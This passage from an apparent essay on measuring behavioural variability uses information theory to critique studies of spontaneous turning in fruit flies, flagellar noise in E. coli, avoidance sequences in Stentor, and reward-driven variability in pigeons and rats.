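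Coarse bins can make even a deterministic system appear to have residual variability. Hafez and colleagues ran two batches of 300 simulations of a double pendulum, whose current state determines its next one. The conditional entropy of the next state should have been zero, but it averaged about 0.17 in one batch and 0.13 in the other. They attribute the remainder to effects such as discretization, which is reasonable. But the same remainder in a robot's actions would satisfy their "choice" condition, so meeting that condition is weak evidence of agency unless the effect of the bins has been checked.

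Cencini and colleagues suggest looking at how the entropy rate changes as the bins shrink. The rate keeps rising for a random process but levels off for deterministic chaos. A finite record often has too little data to estimate the rate at bins small enough to show this difference.

The result also depends on the unit of time. Suppose the light changed ten times a second while the dice device moved once a second. The device would pass if we compared its 2 bits per move with the light's 1 bit per change, but fail if we compared its 2 bits per second with the light's 10. Shannon's limit on devices applies per unit of time, so the rate comparison should also use seconds.

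The result depends on which stimuli the observer records. Suppose a device with four moves responds to both the light and a tone that is high or low at random, but the observer can't hear the tone. The device's behaviour has 2 bits of variability, and the light accounts for 1, so the behaviour seems more variable than its stimuli, with 1 bit of residual variability. Once the observer records the tone too, the stimuli have 2 bits, the residual variability falls to zero, and the device turns out to be a reflex device with two inputs.

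This is a quantitative version of Aristotle's worry about the resting animal. Shannon showed that knowing one variable never increases the average uncertainty about another, so accounting for another stimulus can only lower the true residual variability or leave it unchanged. A measured value is therefore an upper limit. Caves and Schack give the example of a frisbee in a gusty wind. Its path looks unpredictable until someone measures the air upstream in enough detail and calculates the path.

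Recording too many stimuli also causes trouble, but only for the comparison between the entropy of the stimuli and that of the behaviour. If someone recorded every leaf and every birdsong in a forest, the stimuli would have much more entropy than a squirrel's behaviour, and the squirrel would fail the test, as would nearly every other animal in its natural surroundings. The squirrel's residual variability, *H*(*B*|*S*), would not have this problem, because recording stimuli that have no influence on the squirrel does not lower this value. This is a good reason to report *H*(*B*|*S*) itself and to treat "more variable than its stimuli" as a slogan that works in a bare laboratory.

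Looking back over too short a period makes behaviour seem less predictable than it is. Given only the present light, the two-light display has 1 bit of residual variability, but given the last two lights it has none. A device that turned towards the light of three steps ago would seem completely independent of the light until the observer looked back three steps. The same problem arises when predicting behaviour from its own past. In 1948 Shannon estimated that ordinary English is roughly 50% redundant, based on structure over about eight letters. In 1951 he raised the figure to about 75% when he allowed for stretches of up to 100 letters.

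Looking further back quickly increases the amount of data needed. A sequence of ten lights can take 1,024 forms, and a sequence of twenty can take over a million. *Balanced Excitatory and Inhibitory Synaptic Currents Promote Efficient Coding and Metabolic Efficiency* analyses the electrical pulses of nerve cells in "words" of 2 to 64 one-millisecond slots. It estimates total entropy from 60 one-second trials in which the input differed each time, and residual variability from 60 in which the input was the same each time. Sixty seconds contain 60,000 slots, but a word of 16 slots, each with or without a pulse, has 65,536 possible forms. Most of these will never occur, since a cell can't fire again immediately, but the longest words still have far more forms than such a record can sample.

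The usual estimate of variability uses observed frequencies in place of the true probabilities. It is too low on average because a small sample misses rare events and looks more regular than its source. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (Bâ, 2026) gives the first-order errors for *r* stimuli, *s* behaviours and *n* independent observations. Residual variability is underestimated by *r*(*s* − 1)/(2*n*), and mutual information is overestimated by (*r* − 1)(*s* − 1)/(2*n*). Dividing by ln 2, about 0.69, converts these errors from natural units to bits.

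For 20 observations of the dice device, with two lights and four moves, the formulas predict that the estimated residual variability will be about 0.22 bits too low, and that the light will seem to account for about 0.11 bits of the variability in behaviour even though it has no effect. After 2,000 observations both errors are negligible. *Information theoretic analysis of proprioceptive encoding during finger flexion* found the same bias in recordings from monkeys under eight task conditions. Limited sampling affected the conditional entropy more than the total entropy because each condition had only a share of the trials, and this inflated the information that the cells seemed to carry.

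The error becomes serious when the observer also takes many past stimuli into account. Suppose someone watches the dice device for 1,000 steps and sorts its moves by the last ten lights. There is about one observation for each possible history, and a move that has followed a history only once looks as if that history determined it. The estimated residual variability is roughly 0.6 bits, when the true value is 2. Bâ's correction would raise the estimate by 2.2 bits to 2.8, which is impossible because four moves allow at most 2 bits.

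*To BEE or Not to BEE* (La Torre, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 estimators and found that Chao–Shen and Chao–Wang–Jost stood out for settling quickly near the true value. In its opening example, 500 runs of a small program gave an information estimate of 0.004 by simple counting and 0.127 by Chao–Shen, from the same data. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) tried the same two estimators on artificial neural networks. Where samples were scarce, a first-order correction like Bâ's produced information values as low as −3.2 bits, which no real system can have, so an observer could tell that the estimate was wrong. The more sophisticated corrections also went wrong, but "silently", with nothing in the result to show it.

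## Holding the stimulus constant and ruling out noise

The most direct way to test whether behaviour varies on its own is to hold the stimulus constant. A constant stimulus has zero entropy, so it can't explain any variation in behaviour. Any variation that occurs comes from inside the system or from something the experimenter failed to control.

Suppose the light in front of the four devices stays on at the left. The reflex device turns left every time, the noisy reflex device turns the wrong way one time in ten, and the dice device and the counter behave as before. Three of the four therefore vary under a constant stimulus, though the noisy reflex device does so only because its steering is faulty. To rule out noise, experimenters usually look for order in the series of movements, because in the simplest kind of noise each event is independent of the ones before it. The counter would pass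 this test because its moves are perfectly ordered, so a system that isn't noisy may still be deterministic.

### Thirty minutes in a white cylinder

In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior* (2007), Maye, Hsieh, Sugihara and Brembs reported the best-known experiment of this kind, which used fruit flies. They tested what they called the robot hypothesis, that a brain turns input into output by fixed rules and that any remaining variability is noise.

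The researchers glued the head and thorax of each fly to a thin copper hook and let it rest overnight. The next day they hung it from a torque meter in the middle of a cylinder 58 millimetres across, with a lamp behind the walls. The fly could beat its wings but could not rotate, and the meter recorded, twenty times a second, how hard it was trying to turn left or right.

In free flight, a fruit fly goes fairly straight and then turns abruptly, by up to 90 degrees in a twentieth of a second. Biologists call these turns body saccades. Each one appears on the torque meter as a short spike, and the main data were the intervals between successive spikes. Every flight was a continuous 30 minutes. The researchers excluded flies with fewer than 300 spikes because the methods need long series.

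Each of three groups had 13 flies. The first group flew in open loop inside a blank white cylinder. The other two flew in closed loop, with a motor turning the cylinder against the fly's torque. One of these groups saw a single black stripe, which flies try to keep in front of them, and the other saw an even pattern of dashes that gave them no direction to prefer. The stripe group was a comparison, since visual input was known to trigger turns in that condition.

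### Random processes of increasing complexity

The simplest kind of noise would produce turns at a constant average rate, each independent of the last, like the clicks of a Geiger counter near a steady source. In such a Poisson process, intervals become rapidly rarer as they get longer. To test for it, Maye and colleagues used a method others had developed to check random number generators. It treats each set of three successive intervals as a point in space, measures the step from each point to the next, takes the inner product of successive steps and averages the results. For a Poisson process this average has a known value.

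All three groups of flies deviated from the value more than computer-generated Poisson series did. A Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the series to assess whether the groups could come from one population, gave H(3, *N* = 52) = 17.2 and *p* < 0.0007. Each fly group also differed from the simulated group at *p* < 0.03, and the flies had more long intervals than a Poisson process would produce.

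This rules out a constant rate but doesn't show that the intervals have any order. For independent intervals, the average is minus three times their variance, whatever their distribution. If the intervals vary more than those of a Poisson process, the average will therefore differ from the expected value even if they come in random order.

The turns might also come from a Cox process, which is a Poisson process whose rate changes at random. Maye and colleagues built one from each open-loop fly's record by repeatedly drawing a rate at random and then an interval at that rate. They plotted the number of intervals against their length on logarithmic axes. A straight line on such a plot indicates a power law, in which the count falls as a fixed power of the length. If that power is between 1 and 3, they call the distribution a Lévy distribution, which combines many short intervals with occasional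 very long ones. The flies in the blank and the dashed cylinders fell within this range, but so did the Cox process. As the researchers point out, a Lévy pattern therefore can't show whether the flies' turns are random.

Next they tested whether the order of the intervals mattered. They shuffled each fly's intervals 1,000 times to create surrogate data, artificial series with the same interval lengths in a random order. They then compared the original with the shuffled series using the correlation dimension. To calculate it, one treats each run of *d* successive intervals as a point in *d*-dimensional space and finds how quickly the number of points within a given distance of each other grows as that distance increases. As *d* rises, the correlation dimension keeps rising for a random series but levels off for one that depends on only a few variables.

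The flies' values levelled off and those of the Cox process did not, though the researchers call the difference "rather subtle and somewhat subjective". The shuffled series showed a clearer difference. The average probability of getting the original value from a shuffled series was below 0.05 in all three fly groups and above 0.05 for the Cox process. The groups differed (H(3, *N* = 52) = 24.7, *p* < 0.0001).

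Some random processes also have memory. In a branching Poisson process, random events at one level raise the rate of events at the next, so one burst can affect the output for some time. Maye and colleagues simulated a version with ten levels. Shuffling didn't clearly distinguish its output from the flies' behaviour, so they looked for long-range correlations. They kept a running total of the intervals and measured how much it fluctuated over stretches of *t* intervals. If the intervals are independent, the fluctuation grows as *t* to the power ½, just as the typical displacement of a diffusing bead grows with time.

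The exponent differed from ½ in all three fly groups (*p* < 0.001). In the simulated process, it did not differ significantly from ½ in one version but did in another (*p* < 0.04), where it was still lower than in the open-loop flies to which the researchers had fitted that version (*p* < 0.005). They attribute the contrast between the two versions to a nonlinear filter between the levels. But by their description, one filter is a memory that fades exponentially and the other is a moving window of five steps. Both add up weighted past events, which engineers would call linear, so the difference may come from how long the memory lasts. Two versions of one process are also a small sample of the possible random processes with memory.

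### Forecasting the turns

The last method, called the S-map, forecasts the series. It splits the record into a library and a set of points to predict. To forecast what follows a given stretch of flight, it fits an equation to what followed the stretches in the library. A setting called θ determines how much their similarity to the present stretch matters. At zero, all the stretches count equally and one linear rule applies everywhere, while at higher settings, similar stretches count more. If raising θ improves the forecasts, the rule probably changes with the state of the system, which means that the system is nonlinear.

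Forecasts of the flies' intervals improved slightly but consistently with higher θ, though they remained poor. Forecasts of the raw torque were much better and improved more. The method gave the expected results on two artificial series. Forecasts did not improve for a noisy sine wave, but they did for the logistic map, a standard example of chaos. Maye and colleagues conclude that the result "excludes all essentially stochastic models". This conclusion depends on the improvement in the forecasts, but the article gives no significance test for it.

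The raw torque is also harder to interpret because its spikes are highly stereotyped. Once a spike has begun, an observer can probably predict the rest of it. A rule fitted to similar moments would do this better than one fitted to the whole flight, even if the spikes started at random times. The better forecasts may therefore partly reflect the shape of a turn, while the dispute is about what starts it.

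Nerve cells are themselves nonlinear, which could be all that the S-map had detected. To test this, the researchers adapted a simulated agent they call the automat. It has three nonlinear generators, one of which activates the other two, which produce left and right torque and inhibit each other. When the researchers tuned the automat by hand until its output looked like a fly's, the S-map detected no nonlinearity. When they pushed the generators into an unstable range, the nonlinearity appeared, but the output no longer looked like a fly's. They infer that nonlinear parts aren't enough to explain the fly's result, and that its brain must also run under unstable conditions.

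The automat shows that a nonlinear system can produce output that looks linear. It is weaker support for the claim about instability, because that claim generalises from one agent. The simulation also isn't a working model of the fly, since no setting reproduced both the look of the fly's torque and its nonlinearity.

### An initiator in the fly?

Maye and colleagues infer from these results that the fly's brain contains an "initiator", a largely deterministic process that starts turns without a stimulus. This process is unstable, so tiny differences in its state grow until nobody can predict the next turn. The researchers think evolution has tuned it to make flies unpredictable to pursuers and good at searching.

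The conclusion that the flies turned without a visual trigger seems secure. It is less certain that nothing else triggered them, because sounds were uncontrolled. According to the article, sounds did not depend on what the fly did, but a fly might still react to them. The loop was also open only for vision, so the fly could presumably still feel its own wingbeat and the strain at the hook. Even so, each fly turned at least once every six seconds on average, and it seems unlikely that laboratory noise set off every turn. Uncontrolled stimuli are a more serious problem for the order of the turns, since they could change the timing without triggering each turn. Hanging two flies side by side would help to check this, because a shared disturbance should make their turning rates rise and fall together.

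Slow drift is a bigger problem for the shuffling test. A fly might turn at random about once a second for the first 15 minutes and, as it tires, about once every two seconds for the next 15. It would produce roughly 900 intervals in the first half and 450 in the second. Shuffling mixes the two sets, so the original order will look different from the shuffled ones even though the fly turns at random throughout. The test for long-range correlations has the same weakness. Over *t* intervals, the random timing adds 2*t* to the square of the fluctuation, and the difference between the two halves adds 2*t*²/9. For stretches of more than nine intervals, the drift adds more than the random timing does, and the exponent rises from ½ towards 1.

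Maye and colleagues removed slow trends from the raw torque before forecasting it, but not from the intervals. They could not have detected this problem with their Cox process, because they drew each of its rates independently of the last. A Cox process whose rate changes slowly would also fail the shuffling test, so their claim to have ruled out Cox processes in general is too strong.

The Lévy exponents have a different weakness, because the researchers pooled the intervals of all the flies in a group and fitted one straight line to them. Suppose that one fly turns at random every second on average and another every five seconds. In half an hour they produce about 1,800 and 360 intervals, of which about 18 are longer than 15 seconds. A single Poisson process with the same overall average would be expected to produce fewer than one. The pooled data therefore have far too many long intervals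 for a Poisson process, even though each fly's turns follow one. Pooling can't fully explain the flies' departure from a Poisson process, because the researchers also found it when they tested flies individually. The exponents matter to the argument because an exponent near 2 is mathematically best for finding sparse, randomly placed targets, but pooling makes them a poor basis for claims about optimal search.

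The groups were also small, with 13 flies each, but the differences were large enough to detect. These differences were measured only in flies that flew for half an hour, and the minimum of 300 turns selected the more active flies.

Inferring the variability's origin and function from its nonlinearity is a larger step. Maye and colleagues say that random noise points to an extrinsic origin and unstable nonlinearity to an intrinsic one. But the noise sources they list include neural noise and fluctuations in the number of molecules, both of which arise inside the animal. Instability also doesn't show that a process evolved for a purpose, since a fluttering leaf's motion is unstable too. Evidence of function would have to show that variability changes when the change would help the animal, as in other experiments where flies learned to restrict their turning to avoid heat.

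Brembs later described the nonlinearity as an amplifier that can turn small random fluctuations into large differences in behaviour. This fits better with what is known about chaos, but it weakens the contrast between noise and an initiator, because the amplifier needs noise to amplify. In a system where differences double at every step, halving the noise lets an observer predict only one step further. Maye and colleagues are therefore right that less noise would hardly make such a brain more predictable, but the noise would still be one of the causes of the fly's behaviour.

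The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad objected to the conclusions people draw from the experiment about free will. In *Fruit Flies, Feeling and Willing* (2018), he argues that a mechanism with fractal order is still only a mechanism, and that there is no free will without feeling. His argument counts against the article's use of "voluntariness" for what the flies have, but not against its measurements.

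### Turns in free flight

A tethered fly in a blank cylinder is in a very unusual situation, so it would be useful to know how many of a free fly's turns start spontaneously. For *Discriminating External and Internal Causes for Heading Changes in Freely Flying Drosophila* (2013), Censi, Straw and colleagues released 88 hungry flies one at a time into an arena two metres across, with a checkerboard pattern on its wall. Eleven cameras recorded 6,613 rapid turns in about 80 minutes of flight.

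The researchers divided the possible combinations of distance from the wall and heading into 720 cells and calculated the rates of left and right turns in each. They then looked for a single number per cell, representing some feature of what the fly sees there, that could account for both rates. They found one that did so within measurement error in 93% of the cells. The exceptions were cells in which the fly was close to the wall and heading straight at it. They estimate that the stimulus drove about 90% of turns where it was strongest. They conclude that comparatively few turns in free flight are spontaneous, "contrary to previous suggestions".

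According to the abstract, the feature explains 93% of "turning decisions", but this refers to how often flies turn at a given place and heading. Individual turns remain uncertain. In the middle of the arena, where left and right turns are equally likely, the model predicts these odds perfectly but predicts the direction of any one turn no better than chance. That leaves a full bit of residual variability about direction. The method also counts any internal influence that happens to vary with position as an effect of the stimulus, while its remaining baseline includes stimuli the researchers didn't model as well as internal causes.

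The two experiments are therefore compatible. The one with tethered flies shows that flies can turn without a visual trigger. The one with free flies suggests that they may rarely do so, because most of their turns near a wall depend on what they see.

Other researchers have studied the neurons themselves. Brembs cites a study of walking flies, older than the torque-meter experiment, in which the power law disappeared when researchers silenced some neurons in the ellipsoid body, a structure deep in the brain. This intervention is better evidence of an internal cause than any analysis of intervals, although it concerned walking rather than flight. In tethered flies, *A Descending Neuron Correlated with the Rapid Steering Maneuvers of Flying Drosophila* describes a neuron that is active during both spontaneous turns and turns triggered by a visual stimulus. Activating it artificially appears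 to be enough to make the fly turn. The two kinds of turn therefore share at least part of their pathway to the muscles, and the difference between them must lie further upstream.

*Organization of circuits linking descending input to motor output*, a study of the wiring of the fly's nerve cord, could not yet identify which cell in its map is AX, a neuron that earlier work had linked to rapid turns. One cell of roughly similar shape, DNa04, receives input from a region involved in seeing motion and from the central complex, which tracks the fly's heading. *Descending control and regulation of spontaneous flight turns in Drosophila* (2024) describes key cells of a network that generates spontaneous turns, and notes that flies suppress these turns when they travel long distances or fly upwind towards an attractive smell. Elhanan Buchsbaum, Bettina Schnell and colleagues examined another neuron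 involved in rapid turns, DNp03, in research published in 2025 and summarised in the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior's *How fruit flies use their brains for split-second flight decisions*.

*Multiple mechanisms mediate the suppression of motion vision during escape maneuvers* reports that flies' spontaneous turns are more stereotyped in form than the turns they make to escape an approaching object. The unpredictability of spontaneous turns probably lies mainly in their timing and direction.

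### Molecular noise in a bacterium

*E. coli* is a useful comparison because researchers have traced much of its variability to particular molecules. The cell swims when its flagella turn counterclockwise, and it tumbles and ends up facing a new direction when they turn clockwise. In 1976 James Spudich and Daniel Koshland reported that genetically identical cells of a related bacterium, *Salmonella*, behave differently under the same conditions, which they called non-genetic individuality.

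In 2004 biophysicists in Chicago showed that the behaviour of a single *E. coli* cell also varies over time. They attached cells to a slide, in a liquid without food or attractants, and fixed a tiny bead to a flagellum to make its rotation visible. If each switch of direction were independent of the last, the fraction of time spent turning clockwise should have fluctuated little over long periods. In one cell they followed for 170 minutes, that fraction drifted over periods of up to about 15 minutes. There were more long counterclockwise intervals than independent switching would produce, and the interval lengths roughly followed a power law. The drift disappeared when the researchers averaged the records of many cells, so a study of whole populations would have missed it.

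They then tested cells with an altered signalling protein that drove the motor without regulation by the usual network, and the slow drift almost vanished. It also faded when they raised the level of CheR, an enzyme that adjusts the cell's receptors, to about four times normal. *Phenotypic diversity and temporal variability in a bacterial signaling network* later measured signalling inside single cells and found slow fluctuations of about 40% of the average. Cells lacking both CheR and its partner enzyme CheB had no fluctuations on that timescale.

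The bacterium's intervals, like the fly's, have a heavy tail and slow correlations, and they arise from chance in a few chemical reactions. A computer simulation that included this randomness reproduced the pattern. Heavy tails and slow correlations are therefore poor evidence against noise, and the case for the fly's initiator rests mostly on the forecasting results.

The Chicago group suggested that natural selection had favoured the variability, since slightly more CheR would have removed it. But in their simulation a normal cell keeps about half its receptors active, and at that point a small change in the enzyme has a large effect. The variability may therefore be a side effect of the cell's sensitivity. Bano, Mears and colleagues (2023) measured the fluctuations in single cells held in an optical trap, and in *Flagellar dynamics reveal fluctuations and kinetic limit* they describe molecular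 noise as something the network "must cope with".

### One irritant, several answers

*Stentor roeseli* is a trumpet-shaped single cell that anchors itself to debris in ponds. Jennings reported in 1906 that if he kept squirting an irritating powder at one, it changed its response. It would bend away, then alter the beating of its cilia (the tiny hairs that draw in food), then contract, and finally let go and swim off. In 1967 two psychologists failed to replicate this, and many biologists stopped believing it. But the psychologists had used *Stentor coeruleus*, a different species that tends to swim about.

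Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, repeated the work with the right species. Jennings's powder rarely had any effect, so they used plastic beads in a solution containing sodium azide, a poison. Few cells went through the whole sequence, but statistical analysis supported its order. All 44 detachments they analysed came after a contraction. Of the 44 cells that both contracted and showed a milder response, 40 showed the milder response first.

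This differs from the fly experiment because the irritant does trigger the behaviour. Before any pulse of irritant, the cells showed one of the four behaviours in only 10 of 70 observations, so most of what followed was probably a response to it. The experiment can still show whether the same stimulus produces different responses, but it only partly holds the stimulus constant. The researchers gave each pulse when the cell seemed to have settled, not on a fixed schedule, and they acknowledge that the poison may have built up. In one case, though, a single pulse reached two cells, which responded differently.

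Dexter and colleagues plotted the proportion of cells still attached after each successive contraction and found that it fell by about half each time. This would happen if every cell had a 50% chance of letting go after each contraction, regardless of what it had done before. It would also happen if each cell had its own fixed limit, with half the cells letting go after one contraction, a quarter after two, and so on. Since a cell usually lets go only once in an experiment, we can't tell from the curve whether the variation comes from chance within each cell or fixed differences between cells.

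Maye and colleagues took departures from randomness as a sign that the fly's brain controls its turns. Dexter and colleagues found a choice in *Stentor* that looks perfectly random and present it as part of complex decision-making. Both readings can be reasonable, because the *Stentor* choice occurs at one point in an ordered sequence, after the cell has contracted and usually after milder responses.

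## Testing whether variability changes with its consequences

The order in a series of turns could not show whether a fly controls its own variability. A more direct test is to change whether variation is rewarded. Controlled variability rises when unpredictable behaviour brings a reward and falls when regular behaviour does, while noise stays at the same level in both cases. All four devices would fail this test. The dice device would still produce 2 bits per move if only left turns brought a reward, and the counter would keep to its fixed order if only unpredictable moves did.

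Neuringer and Jensen (2010), in *Operant Variability and Voluntary Action*, base a theory of voluntary behaviour on this contrast. Psychologists in Skinner's tradition call emitted behaviour an operant when its consequences affect how it recurs. A rat will learn to press a lever harder, faster or in a different place if food depends on it. Neuringer and Jensen argue that rewards can also adjust how unpredictable behaviour is.

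Their theory claims that voluntary acts produce rewards or aim at them, that rewards and the cues that signal them affect both the form of the act and how predictable it is, and that people who observe such behaviour judge it to be voluntary. A voluntary act may therefore be as predictable as a reflex. Drivers nearly always brake at a red light, but a driver with a reason to surprise someone could do something else.

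### The lag rule and the yoked control

Suzanne Page and Allen Neuringer published the standard experiment in 1985. A pigeon made eight pecks per trial, each on a left (L) or right (R) key, which allows 2⁸ = 256 sequences. Under a lag-*n* rule, a sequence earns food only if it differs from each of the last *n* sequences. With *n* = 5, a bird that pecked LLLLRRRR got food if it had not produced that sequence in the previous five trials. Otherwise it got a short timeout without food.

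Under this rule, a bird pecking at random would earn food on about 98% of trials, because each earlier sequence has a 1 in 256 chance of matching the new one. A bird could also earn food every time by cycling through six sequences, but it would have to keep track of its place in a routine of 48 pecks. The pigeons varied their sequences a great deal and earned food on most trials.

The birds might still have varied without being rewarded for it, and animals often become more variable when food arrives only some of the time. Page and Neuringer therefore added a yoked control. The computer recorded which trials of a session had ended in food and which in a timeout. In a later phase, the same bird got food and timeouts on the corresponding trials, whatever it pecked. The birds could still vary, but they now tended to peck one key repeatedly.

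The yoked phase matters because pigeons keep varying their behaviour even when food doesn't depend on it. When University of Iowa researchers gave pigeons food for pecking five buttons in any order, the birds used fewer orders over time but never settled on one. Some variability would therefore occur in both phases, so the evidence that consequences control variability is the difference in variability between them.

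A badly chosen rule can also hide an animal's ability to vary its behaviour. In 1982 Barry Schwartz required pigeons to peck each of two keys exactly four times per trial, in a different order from the previous trial. They earned food on only 36% of trials, and he concluded that reward cannot produce variability. But only 70 of the 256 possible eight-peck sequences contain four pecks on each key, so a bird pecking at random would have earned food even less often. When Page and Neuringer dropped the four-peck limit, their birds succeeded on more than 90% of trials.

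### What the U-value measures

Most of these experiments report variability as a U-value, which is the entropy of the sequences divided by the highest entropy possible. If there are *n* possible sequences and the *i*th makes up a share *p*ᵢ of the total,

*U* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ / log₂ *n*

Suppose a bird has only four possible sequences. If it uses all four equally often, its entropy is 2 bits, the maximum, and *U* is 1. If it uses one sequence on 70% of trials and each of the others on 10%, that sequence contributes −0.7 log₂ 0.7, or 0.36 bits, and the other three contribute 0.33 bits each. The total is 1.36 bits, and *U* is 0.68. If it uses only one sequence, *U* is 0.

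A bird that goes through all four sequences in a fixed order also has a U-value of 1, like the counter, and would earn food on every trial under a lag-3 rule. Nergaard and Holth (2020), in *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension*, object to treating the U-value as a measure of unpredictability because it depends only on how often each sequence occurs. They cite a study in which pigeons with long training fell into fixed routines of four-peck sequences under lag-1 and lag-5 rules, but not under a lag-10 rule, presumably because the routine would have been too long to keep up.

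### Setting the level of variability

If rewards control variability as they control force or speed, they should be able to set it at intermediate levels. Grunow and Neuringer tested this in 2002 with a threshold rule, under which a sequence earns food only if the animal has used it on no more than a set proportion of recent trials. Rats made three responses per trial on two levers and a key, so 27 sequences were possible. A rat responding at random would use each sequence on 1/27 of trials, or 0.037. The four groups of rats had thresholds of 0.037, 0.055, 0.074 and 0.37.

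The stricter the threshold, the more the rats' behaviour varied, as measured by U-value. The researchers then kept the thresholds but made food rarer. Variability fell slightly in the strictest group and rose slightly in the most lenient one. If scarce food simply made rats erratic, all the groups should have become more variable.

Animals can also switch between levels of variability. Page and Neuringer rewarded pigeons for repeating the sequence LRRLL when the keys were blue and for varying their sequences when the keys were red. The colours changed after every ten rewards. The birds learned to repeat under blue and vary under red, and they learned the opposite when the researchers swapped the colours.

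In *Choosing to Vary and Repeat*, Neuringer (1992) let pigeons choose between varying and repeating their behaviour. The birds made sequences of four pecks on two keys, left (L) and right (R). A sequence counted as varied if it differed from each of the previous three, and as repeated if it matched any of them. After LLLL, LLLR and LLRR, for example, RRRR was a variation and LLLL a repetition. Neuringer changed the proportion of food that each kind earned, and the birds' choices changed with it, as pigeons' choices between two keys normally do.

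Some of the repetitions were probably by-products of an attempt to vary, because with 16 possible sequences, a bird pecking at random would match one of its last three on about 18% of trials. This doesn't affect the main result, because the share of accidental matches would have stayed the same if the birds had pecked at random throughout.

### Does reward act on variability itself?

Both sides agree that lag and threshold rules make animals more variable, but the critics deny that reward acts on variability as such. Armando Machado points out that these rules always reward sequences the animal has used rarely or not recently, and withhold food from the ones it uses most. This weakens strong habits and strengthens weak ones until none dominates. Lourenço Barba's "balance hypothesis" is similar. On both accounts, the bird learns many particular habits of nearly equal strength, so an observer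 looking at the whole session sees variability.

Nergaard and Holth develop this into an objection to the yoked control. Suppose a pigeon under a lag-1 rule has just earned food with LLRR. The food makes it more likely to peck LLRR again, but repeating the sequence earns nothing. This withholding of reward, called extinction, makes behaviour more variable for a time. The bird tries another sequence and earns food, and the process starts again. A yoked bird gets the same number of rewards whatever it pecks, so it can peck LLLL on every trial and still get food often enough to maintain the habit. The yoked control therefore equalises how often food arrives, but not the extinction of particular sequences.

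This objection is a good one, but the yoked control excludes the simplest version of the critics' account. A bird that repeated its last sequence after food and changed it after a timeout would vary under a lag-1 rule, and it would vary just as much in the yoked phase, because its food and timeouts would come in the same order. Since real pigeons vary much less in that phase, their variability can't be only an immediate reaction to missing a reward. The critics have to rely on the slower process, in which the strengths of habits build up over many trials.

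Machado also showed that variable sequences can arise when nothing requires them. In 1997, according to an abstract reprinted by Behaviorist Book Club, he gave pigeons food for eight-peck sequences that contained a certain number of switches between the keys. Galizio, in *Mechanisms Underlying Reinforced Behavioral Variability*, reports considerable variability and contrasts Machado's explanation with Neuringer's, in which the bird treats each peck as a random event. Machado's explanation could work because a bird needs only a tendency to switch about half the time to produce many different sequences. An eight-peck sequence has seven places to switch keys, so a bird can make exactly four switches, for example, in 35 ways, or 70 counting both starting keys.

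Some results are also odd if variability is an ordinary operant. Rewards normally have the strongest effect on the responses closest to them, but Nergaard and Holth point out that animals become more repetitive as food approaches, even when food depends on variation. Short sequences are normally easier to learn than long ones, but under a lag rule animals succeed more often with long ones. A forced pause between pecks also helps. Morris found in 1987 that pigeons making four-peck sequences under a lag-2 rule met the rule on fewer than 32% of trials when they could peck freely, and on about 75% when two seconds of darkness followed each peck. Random pecking would have met it on about 88%.

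Neuringer and Jensen think much of the same evidence suggests that the animals have something like an internal random generator. If the pigeons avoided repetition by remembering earlier trials, longer sequences should have made the task harder. Under a lag-3 rule, a bird would need to remember 12, 18 or 24 pecks as its sequences grew from four to six to eight pecks. A bird pecking at random would succeed more often as the sequences grew, on about 82%, 95% and 99% of trials. The pigeons did succeed more often with longer sequences. A later experiment used two, four and eight keys, and shortened the sequences as keys were added so that there were always 64 possible sequences. The results again fitted a random generator.

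They also cite experiments in which rats either repeated LLRR or varied their sequences. Forced pauses of up to 20 seconds between presses, which presumably made it harder to remember the previous press, disrupted the repetition but improved success at varying. Similarly, within a single session, drunk rats failed when cued to repeat but varied as well as they did when sober.

These results show that variable pressing needs less memory than repetition, but they are weak evidence for a generator that the rat controls. A rat that loses its place in a sequence will press less regularly, and a lag rule rewards irregularity whatever its source. The alcohol experiment would have been more informative if it had also required the drunk rats to produce intermediate levels of variability. Neuringer and Jensen expect drunk people to vary well but to be poor at adjusting how much they vary.

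The colour cues are better evidence against the critics. In 1998 Denney and Neuringer alternated a threshold rule with a yoked condition, each with its own cue, and gave equal amounts of food in both. The difference in variability was largest just after the cue changed, before extinction could have had much effect in the new condition. The rats had evidently learned which cue meant that variation was required. Machado and Barba could answer that each cue had become linked to its own set of habits, many weak ones for one cue and a few strong ones for the other. This seems possible, and the experiment doesn't rule it out.

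Removing food altogether gives mixed evidence. In a study whose abstract Behaviorist Book Club reprints, pigeons varied their responses under a lag rule in two alternating conditions. When the experimenters stopped the food in one condition, variability fell only there. If extinction simply made the birds more variable, variability should have risen. But the process the critics propose needs both rewards and their absence, so it would also weaken once the food stopped.

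If an animal can learn to vary in general, this ability should carry over to situations where it has no habits yet. Neuringer and Jensen describe an unpublished undergraduate thesis from 2000 that tested this. Rats earned food for doing something new with an object, such as touching a soup can, then rolling it, then poking their noses inside. They did this with ten objects in turn. The researcher then put each rat in a large enclosure with 30 unfamiliar objects, each hiding a piece of food. The trained rats explored many more objects and found much more of the food than rats that had only been handled or had only spent time with the ten objects.

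The extinction of particular habits can't easily explain this, because the objects were new. But many of the control rats stayed close to the walls, which suggests fear, so training may have made the other rats bolder rather than better at varying their behaviour. Nergaard and Holth recommend experiments with a few clearly different actions instead of long sequences on identical keys, because nobody knows whether a pigeon treats LRRLLRLR as one action or eight. They report that in existing work with distinct actions, animals repeat what has just earned food and then stop when it no longer does.

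On either account, passing the test shows that the animals' variability depends on its consequences, so it isn't noise in the sense used here. It remains unproven that an animal can adjust how unpredictable it is in the way it can adjust how hard it presses, which is a stronger claim.

### What observers take for a voluntary choice

The theory's fourth claim is about observers, so it doesn't depend on how the variability arises. Neuringer, Jensen and Piff asked people to watch dots on a screen choose repeatedly among three gambles. A dot changed colour when it won. The participants rated how well each dot represented a human player's voluntary choices.

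Each dot chose at random, with probabilities that depended on its earlier winnings. One "strict matcher" chose each gamble in exact proportion to its wins, so if it had won 50 times on the first gamble, 30 on the second and 20 on the third, it chose them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Others spread their choices more evenly, which made them harder to predict. With the same wins, one of these used probabilities of about 0.40, 0.33 and 0.28. Still others favoured the best gamble more strongly than the strict matcher did.

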